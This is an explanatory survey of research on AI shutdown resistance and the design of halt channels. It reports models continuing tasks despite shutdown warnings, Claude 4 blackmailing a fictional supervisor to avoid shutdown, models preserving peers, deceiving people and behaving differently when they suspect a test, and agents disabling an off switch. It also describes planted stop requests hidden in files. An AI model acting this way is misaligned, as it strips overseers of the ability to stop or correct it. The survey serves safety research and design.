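The most discussed experiment on shutdown resistance gave models a chance to interfere with the stop directly. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

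In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the prompt explained that they should comply even if this interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

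The models had access to the shutdown script in their working environment, much as if a process had access to the interrupt mask and handler. The experiment therefore measured how often models use such access, not how they behave when they lack it.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to read the results as evidence that dangerous systems will be impossible to shut down. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, and stubborn resistance was largely confined to one of the thirteen models. Finally, in a reply, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind removed the effect by making the instructions clearer.

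The DeepMind team built a similar environment and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately fetched the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

| What the instructions told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
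| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and the model should comply by fetching the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in all 500 runs. When the team moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time. The models' behaviour therefore depended on whether stopping would leave a task unfinished. If they had a strong general drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have had some effect.

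Neither team claims that the models had such a drive, so they disagree mainly about how reassuring the other explanation is. If the reason to resist comes from the task in the prompt, another sentence in the prompt can override it. But almost any unfinished task gives an agent the same reason to avoid being stopped, and a rule against blocking a shutdown script doesn't cover persuading the operator or starting a copy elsewhere. The wording of the prompt also matters. The DeepMind team found that the clearer prompts written by Schlatter and colleagues worked less well than its own.

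Under either explanation, anyone building a halt channel should put the sentence that gives shutdown priority in every system prompt. It is easy to add, and it removed nearly all the resistance in these tests. But it is still an in-band safeguard and can't replace a stop outside the model.

### Pressure on the people who decide

Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested whether a model would put pressure on the person who could shut it down. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

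Lynch and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 16 models from several developers, and models again acted to preserve themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the study and rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". The scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so they may have measured problem-solving under an artificial constraint. Some models also referred in their reasoning to their value to the organisation rather than their own survival. Lynch and colleagues thought the artificial setting might have made their results too low.

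In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that constraint. They used a language model to write workplace scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful and the agent always had at least one harmless way to solve the problem. Each scenario included a possible motive for misconduct. A second model judged whether the agent had taken a particular harmful action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. People who checked a sample of 60 runs agreed with that judgment in 95 percent of them.

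| Motive in the scenario | Runs with the harmful action, averaged over 21 agents |
|---|---|
| Threat of shutdown or new restrictions | 15.8% |
| A shortcut that saves effort | 26.0% |
| All five motives together | 20.9% |

The 15.8 percent is the rate of harmful actions in scenarios that involve a threat of shutdown. It isn't a rate of refusing shutdown, because some of those actions would do nothing to prevent one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate is below average because developers have trained models with shutdown in mind. But the scenarios differ from one motive to another, so the comparison can't show how many of the harmful actions the threat caused. Blackmail occurred in only 0.3 percent of the scenarios designed to invite it. Deception, which would be more useful for influencing an operator unnoticed, occurred in 37 percent of the scenarios designed to invite deception.

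Models may also interfere with attempts to stop other agents. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models running. They did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers' suggested explanations include patterns learned from human writing and a general aversion to harming other agents, but these are guesses. An operator who uses one model to monitor or shut down another should at least test the two together, and should not make the stop depend on the first model's cooperation.

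### Stop requests in everyday work

More recent models have done much better at obeying a plain request to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, both released in the summer of 2026. They cut off recordings of agents at work, added a stop request and recorded the model's next reply. They used 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (sessions between developers and coding agents). They tried six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

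The harness identified the model's trusted operator and provided a tool to check whether that operator had signed the stop request. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or run the check. Models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three. Even at that low rate, a company that issued 100,000 stop requests a day could see up to 300 of them fail.

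The researchers also ran both benchmarks without the signature check, so the model could not verify who had sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, they then hid stop requests in files and database results that the agents read. The correct response to these requests was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
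|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Fable 5's results suggest that much of what looks like resistance to stopping comes from doubt about whether the request is genuine. It ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check, and a planted request stopped it only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error and obeyed stop requests from almost anyone. The last column gives only a rough ranking, because each model received just 32 planted requests, all worded the same way. Still, an operator who wants an agent to obey genuine stop requests and ignore false ones should give it a way to tell them apart.

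The signature check doesn't prevent every failure to stop. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the replies that failed to stop came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was authentic, then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for continuing was that the request looked suspicious, although the agent had used the check in few of those cases. A separate model categorised these explanations, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

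The wording of a request had a large effect. Without the signature check, one warning told models that they had used 95 percent of their token budget and should stop immediately. They ignored it in 21 percent of tests on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench. They ignored an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer in only 1 percent and 3 percent, respectively. In some replies, models treated the budget warning as a deadline. In the main tests, for example, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This looks harmless, but it is a case of acting before the stop. A stop request should therefore not suggest that a little time remains.

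The effect of timing differed between the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the share of ignored requests rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a recording to 1.2 percent near the end, where more replies included the claim that the task was almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, the share was highest around the middle.

Models rarely said that they were ignoring an unsigned request. Of the 502 replies in which the model failed to stop when no check was available, 77 percent neither refused nor postponed, and in most of those the model continued the task. A controller that waits for an open refusal would miss these cases, so it should instead watch for further tool calls and stop the agent from outside if any arrive.

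### Tests that look like tests

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to order a stop would get a perfect score, because their test begins when the order arrives. The harness also blocked the model's further commands, and a reply promising to stop did not prove that any process had ended. In the other experiments, the shutdown threat was immediate and obvious. The two self-preservation studies covered by *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* did not test slower strategies, such as hiding capabilities, gathering resources or preventing a stop long in advance. None of the experiments described here measured how often agents arrange for work to continue elsewhere or leave misleading notes for a later session.

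In most of these experiments, the model also got its goal from the prompt. A model might resist more strongly if it had learned its goal in training, and an extra sentence in the prompt might not override that goal.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation.

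| Source of the transcript | Before the stop request | With the stop request |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SWE-chat | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The benchmark tasks looked like tests from the start, while the developers' sessions did not, but adding a stop request to those sessions nearly doubled their score. Formal stop requests are rare in ordinary work, so receiving one may suggest a test. The score of 0.79 is hard to interpret, though, because the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a reference set of transcripts from real use. The judges may also notice different clues from those that influenced the models under test.

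A model that recognizes it is being tested could resist shutdown either less or more than it otherwise would. It might comply because it has learned that evaluators reward compliance, which would make the measured rate of resistance too low. It might also resist because it thinks the shutdown is part of a puzzle. The DeepMind team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had considered this possibility in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply. After an explicit warning it failed less often, but it had considered the possibility in 89 percent of the remaining failures. Some of the resistance measured in that environment may therefore never occur outside a test.

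There is little clear evidence so far that telling a model a scenario is real or simulated changes its behavior. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 400 scenarios, it took the harmful action in 21.25 percent of them when told they were real and 18.75 percent when told they were simulated. The difference is ten scenarios, which could easily be chance. An operator therefore can't correct a test result by adding a fixed margin for how much worse a model behaves in real use.

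## Designing agents that have no reason to interfere with a stop

An agent that foresees a stop may gain something by interfering with it. Let V be the value of carrying on rather than stopping, measured by whatever goal the agent's choices serve. The chance of a stop is p₀ if the agent does nothing and p₁ if it interferes, and c is what the interference costs in time or resources. If a stop is worth zero, the agent expects (1 − p₀)V when it does nothing and (1 − p₁)V − c when it interferes. Interfering therefore pays when

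(p₀ − p₁)V > c.

Suppose the agent faces a 30 percent chance of a stop, and attacking the stopping mechanism would cut this to 5 percent. With V = 100 and c = 5, the left side is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which exceeds c, so the agent gains by attacking. If the agent can't affect the mechanism, just as a process can't affect the timer, the chance stays at 30 percent. Then p₁ = p₀, the left side is zero, and an attack would leave the agent worse off by 5. This holds however large V is, so an unmaskable halt channel removes the motive to attack it as well as the means. But the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that wrongly expects to break the channel may still try.

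The incentive to persuade the operator is harder to remove. If a misleading progress report lowers the chance that the operator orders a stop from 30 to 20 percent, the left side is 10, which still exceeds 5. Shorter tasks would help by lowering V. With V = 40, the same report would gain the agent only 4. A policy of stopping every agent caught in an attempt raises p₁ only for attempts that someone notices.

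Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), distinguish the points at which a shutdown can fail. The agent first makes a decision that can influence whether a person asks it to shut down, then decides whether to obey. A separate variable records whether the system and any subagents have shut down. An agent that obeys every order can still fail at the first point by preventing the order from being given.

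Researchers have proposed several ways to change the agent itself, so that it has no reason to interfere even where it could.

| Proposal | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Makes V zero |
| Safe interruptibility | Keeps past interruptions out of what the agent learns about the value of its actions |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Makes V negative, by the agent's own estimate, when the operator wants a stop |
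| Stochastic choice | Makes the agent disregard the difference between p₀ and p₁ |
| Lexical priority | Ranks obeying a stop order above any amount of task value |
| A goal of shutdown | Makes V negative from the start |

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong gave the problem its name in *Corrigibility* (2015). Thorstad lists their four requirements for a corrigible agent:

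- it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

An operating system doesn't need a process to meet these requirements, but they matter for agents that might get around the stop button or build other agents without one.

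Utility indifference adds a correcting term to the agent's score so that a press of the button costs it nothing. Let U be the score for ordinary work and S the score for shutting down after a press. For each plan, the designer adds to S the difference between two averages:

correction = E[U | no press] − E[S | press].

If the chance of a press is p, the plan's expected score is then

(1 − p) E[U | no press] + p (E[S | press] + correction) = E[U | no press].

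The agent's expected payoff no longer depends on p, the chance of a press. An agent that expects 100 from its work expects 100 whether p is 30 percent or 5 percent, and giving up 5 to change p would leave it with 95.

But the formula covers only the case where nobody presses the button, so the agent plans as if nobody will. It has no reason to repair a broken button, which violates the third requirement, or to build a working one into a copy of itself. This version of the correction can also create a new reason to interfere. Suppose a project earns 100 or 0 with equal chances, so the agent expects 50. If the agent can arrange for the operator to press the button exactly when the project fails, the average over the cases where nobody presses it rises to 100. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, finds some promise in indifference but notes that Soares and colleagues had already identified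 several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If an operator often stops a robot in one corridor, the robot collects less reward there and may learn to avoid the corridor. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined safe interruptibility, a property that rules out this kind of learning. Newspapers called their work a "big red button". In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues call this description misleading, arguing that it is easy to install a kill switch but hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

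The definition describes interruptions by a rule for when one begins, a policy that the agent follows while it lasts, and the probability θ that it takes effect at a given step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns a policy that would collect as much reward as possible in the long run if there were no further interruptions.

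Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(x, a), each estimating the total reward that follows from action a in situation x. After the agent takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in situation y, it makes the update

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α (r + γ max Q(y, a′)).

Here α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over every action a′ available in y, so the update uses the best next action even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next, which during an interruption is the action the operator forced on it.

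Suppose a robot reaches a junction where making a delivery is worth 10 and returning to base is worth nothing, and the operator sends it back half the time. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the step to the junction at 10, while Sarsa averages 10 and 0 and values it at 5. If an uninterrupted detour leads to a delivery worth 7, only the Sarsa robot learns to take it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy. The computation then comes out as if the interruption had not occurred, much as it does when a kernel saves a program's registers.

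Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. An operator who tried to interrupt at every step could prevent this, so the proofs let some interruptions fail, with θ approaching 1 only gradually. That is tolerable in a simulator but not in an emergency stop.

El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that safe interruptibility can also disappear when several agents learn together. In their example, Adam's self-driving car travels ahead of Bob's on a narrow road, and Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake, even though his control still works. This can happen even if each car's learning method is safely interruptible on its own.

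The replacement definition requires that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect the updates they make for a given situation and set of actions. Q-learning can meet this requirement if every agent observes what all the others do. If each agent observes only its own actions, Q-learning doesn't meet it even in games with a single situation, because an agent learns from its partners' interrupted behaviour. A signal that marks interruptions fixes this by letting the agents discard the interrupted experiences.

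All of this concerns what an agent learns from earlier interruptions. It doesn't cover an agent that reads about tomorrow's shutdown in a calendar and works out what it would lose by being shut down.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyzes an agent that tries to serve a person's interests and knows that its estimate of them may be wrong. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or press the off switch.

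Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which is true.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the harmful action.

The agent does best by leaving the switch alone. The person presses it only when carrying on would be worth −20, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the press.

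People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, in either direction, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth less than 4, the value of acting at once, if the person errs more than a third of the time. A more confident agent tolerates fewer errors. If it puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring is worth less once the person errs more than about 2 percent of the time. The agent's willingness to accept a stop therefore depends on its confidence, which may be misplaced.

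*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a more general version for agents that learn a person's preferences from examples. If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the person sometimes errs and the agent has no uncertainty, deferring is never the best choice. If the person sometimes errs and the agent is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on the numbers in the particular case.

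They also found a problem with how companies collect preference data. Annotators usually have to choose the better of two answers and can't reply that the two are incomparable. Someone forced to choose in such a case may choose differently on another day. This inconsistency makes a sensible person look error-prone to an agent that learns from the choices, which gives the agent less reason to defer.

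The agent may also prefer to disable the switch if it has another way to learn what the person would have told it, since it can then learn the answer before deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to this possibility, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised. In the example above, suppose that doing this reduces the value of the outcome by 1. The agent then expects 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 6.8 from deferring to a person who errs 10 percent of the time. It disables the switch because it estimates that doing so is in the person's interest.

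*The Veto Variable* conjectures that real agents will usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument for deferring does not apply. It also acknowledges Paul Christiano's rival view that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising avoiding shutdown. Neither view has been proved. The main disagreement is whether deference learned in training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

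### Three theorems about preferences

Thornley asked how much a designer must assume about an agent before those assumptions imply problems with its shutdown button. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice changes only the chance of a press. Most of the theorem's six conditions require the agent to choose in an orderly way. For instance, it must think at least one step ahead, and its preferences can't run in a circle. Another condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. An agent that meets the conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, and will reliably try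 to cause one if it prefers what follows a press. Any preference is enough because c is zero here.

The second theorem makes it difficult to design an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers finding more facts to finding fewer. It could find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in at least 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

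The third theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to avoid or cause a shutdown. Suppose an agent will give up one unit of success now for two later, so it prefers ⟨5, 10⟩ to ⟨6, 8⟩, where the numbers are its success at the first and second steps. If it also prefers ⟨6, 8⟩ to ⟨6, shutdown⟩, then it prefers ⟨5, 10⟩ to ⟨6, shutdown⟩ and will sacrifice a unit now to avoid the shutdown. An agent that prefers the shutdown will make a similar sacrifice to cause it. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

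To escape the theorems, a designer has to break at least one of their conditions. Training the agent to dislike tampering with the button would break one, but Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thornley instead proposes giving up completeness, the assumption that for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The agent can then have preferential gaps, like a person torn between two careers who may still be torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary. A person who was exactly indifferent would take the higher offer.

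### Training for stochastic choice

Thornley proposes using gaps in an agent's preferences to make it neutral about when it shuts down. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward designed to produce this behaviour. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins, and can press a button in the game that delays its shutdown. In round i, a coin of value v earns

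λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of possible run lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The first factor penalises repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run twice. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best strategy is to choose one at random each time.

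Researchers hope that an agent trained this way will also refuse to give up points to change its chance of being shut down. Suppose a short run is worth 2 points and a long run 10, with equal chances, and the agent can give up one point to raise the chance of the long run to 90 percent. Its average score would rise from 6 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so an ordinary agent would give up the point. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Giving up the point would leave it with 1 instead of 2 in the short run and 9 instead of 10 in the long run, so it keeps the point.

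The first experiments used very simple agents in a single game. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and tested them on 200 games with layouts they had not seen. The networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality with two training methods, out of a maximum of 1, while conventionally trained networks scored zero. The neutral networks also collected 74 percent of the coins available for the run length they had chosen, while the conventional ones collected 67 and 64 percent. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the networks from memorising the training games.

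*Towards shutdownable agents*, the latest version of the experiments, trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about runs of different lengths. It then tested them on 500 questions of a new kind, in which a model could give something up to make it more likely that it would be shut down later rather than sooner.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
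|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the long run | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% → 29.7% | 41.8% → 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% → 0.6% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

The training carried over to a kind of choice it had not included, which is the most encouraging result for the proposal so far. But assigning a 23 to 30 percent probability to paying is still far from never paying. An earlier test with a smaller Llama model used 100 questions that offered the option of influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained model chose that option 91 percent of the time and the neutral one 47 percent. These were answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers have not yet tested agents that use tools.

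An operator can't count on a neutral agent to refuse interference that has little downside or is a side effect of useful work. In control questions, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent when delaying shutdown had no downside, and it favoured the delay when that also improved its score within each run length. The trained Llama model tended to avoid delaying shutdown even in those cases, so the two models had learned somewhat different rules.

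Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't start subagents. A neutral agent will start one if doing so looks useful for every possible run length. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* defends the proposal by arguing that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them, so people should be able to notice them. This is plausible, but it assumes that someone is looking and that the agent would have to give something up to hide the copies.

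### Ranking the stop order first

A more direct idea is to give the agent a large bonus for obeying a stop order. Benavoli and colleagues show why no finite bonus is always large enough. Suppose each task is worth 10 and obeying is worth 25. The agent obeys if disobeying would let it finish two more tasks, worth 20, but not if it could finish three, worth 30. The designer would have to know in advance how many tasks the agent might face. An infinite bonus fails too. Infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so an obedient agent would get the same total reward for good work as for bad.

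Their solution is lexical priority, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent scores each option with a pair of numbers, the first for compliance and the second for the task. It compares the second numbers only when the first are tied. Obeying with no tasks finished, [1, 0], therefore beats disobeying with three tasks finished, [0, 30], or even three million. Between two obedient options, the agent chooses the one with the higher task score.

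The first number has to depend on the operator's current order. If the operator has asked for a shutdown, shutting down scores 1. If not, staying on scores 1, so the agent has no reason to shut itself down without an order. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn this from examples. If the training data omit whether the operator had ordered a stop, the agent learns a fixed preference for shutting down or staying on, whichever was more common. They therefore suggest building the ranking into the agent and having it learn only the value of tasks, though how to build the ranking in remains an open problem.

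Current models don't reliably rank instructions in this way. Benavoli and colleagues cite a shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is supposed to take precedence. An operator who relies on such an instruction should test it in both places.

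A strict ranking also works poorly under uncertainty. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive. An agent that ranked compliance first might use all its resources to increase the chance that it could obey a future order, even if only from 99.99 to 99.999 percent. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown order is easier to handle than most rules because it is clear, as long as the surrounding equipment can take over safely when the agent stops.

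The proof also takes the operator's order as given, so it leaves the agent free to persuade the operator not to give one.

### An agent whose goal is its own shutdown

The last proposal reverses the usual incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea from earlier work by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson. A weak agent can't reach the shutdown button, so it does the work instead. An agent capable enough to be dangerous can reach the button and switches itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

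Conitzer's design places a deliberately weak sandbox inside one that is as strong as possible. An agent that escapes the inner sandbox can reach a simple, reliable shutdown button. Every dangerous ability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the agent down when it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then immediately achieve its goal of being shut down, without doing anything else online. To guard against manipulation of people, the designers could provide puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than real manipulation and open the inner sandbox when solved.

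An informal theorem states that developers will never create a dangerous agent if four assumptions hold for every dangerous combination of abilities.

1. Some weaker combination is already enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an agent of intermediate ability before they try anything stronger.
3. That agent immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. Developers then stop creating stronger agents.

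The proof is short because the intermediate agent always shuts down before the dangerous agent would exist. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and states them partly to show what could go wrong. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or abilities may jump too far from one agent to the next. The agent may finish its work before shutting down because it was trained to complete every task. Developers may react to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. Perez thinks no engineer can ensure that the fourth assumption holds, since it concerns what companies will do under competition.

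Giving an agent the goal of being shut down is also dangerous. With V = −100, an agent gains 30 by raising the chance of a shutdown from 30 to 60 percent, so if people shut down agents that misbehave, it has a reason to misbehave. Conitzer's easy button is meant to make misbehaving unnecessary for a capable agent, but an agent that can't reach the button might still be able to annoy or frighten its operator. Conitzer also considers an agent that first makes large changes to the world to be sure of staying off, and one that delays its own shutdown to help similar agents achieve theirs.

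Even a successful valve could do harm, because people might depend on an agent for years before it reached the shutdown button. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves. The agent might also waste effort trying to escape, although a well-designed one should soon give up and turn to its work. In any case, the shutdown button needs a working halt channel to stop the agent.

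### How strong is the case for these designs?

Thorstad argues that the theory behind these proposals proves less than people often think. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad considers whether an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe would resist a request to shut down. The familiar argument is that it would, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh its reasons to stay on. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

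Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent that receives an urgent request to stop learns that carrying on may be harmful, which can make V negative, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it has defied a request, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition that the agent be indifferent to tampering.

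Thorstad also objects to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is just as likely to steal an albino one as to leave it alone. Modern models generalise much better than this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do under the values it has.

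These are good objections to treating the theorems as forecasts, but they don't show that resistance is unlikely. Thornley partly anticipates them, arguing that nobody can yet predict a trained system's behaviour well enough to be confident that it will respect the button in every likely situation. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent would not necessarily cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They disagree mainly about how far to trust an ordinary, imperfect concern for people's wishes. Someone building a halt channel doesn't have to settle this, just as Anderson could design for a malicious user without claiming that most users were malicious.

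The objection that neutral agents lose reward matters more in choosing a design. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. A conventional agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short run is worth 1 point and the long run 1,000, the conventional agent earns 1,000 and the neutral one 500.5 on average. The number of points lost has no upper limit, but when the two lengths are equally likely, it never exceeds half of what the conventional agent earns. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

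They chose that measure deliberately and acknowledge that it differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They also expect the loss to be smaller outside such games. When the length of a run is uncertain, a neutral agent works as well as it can for each possible length rather than choosing between lengths at random, much as people might if they were certain they couldn't change their chance of dying. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether such agents are useful in practice. How much usefulness is lost probably depends on the job. An agent that summarises documents seldom needs to prolong its own run, but a delivery robot might decline to spend ten minutes recharging if it had been trained to treat a flat battery as a shutdown.

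## Testing a halt channel and judging the result

An agent with no reason to resist a stop will still keep running if the halt channel fails. The channel may go unused for months or years, so a fault can stay hidden until someone needs the channel. Operators can find such faults by deliberately stopping an agent in conditions close to a real emergency and measuring what happens.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

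Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router was ordinary software, but an agent's halt channel could fail in the same ways. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement with the company, reconstructs what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

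1. An old function called Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. The counter was the function's only stop.
2. Knight gave up Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's program, which disabled the stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag for switching on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
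4. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with that flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the open, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

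Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so technicians looked for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

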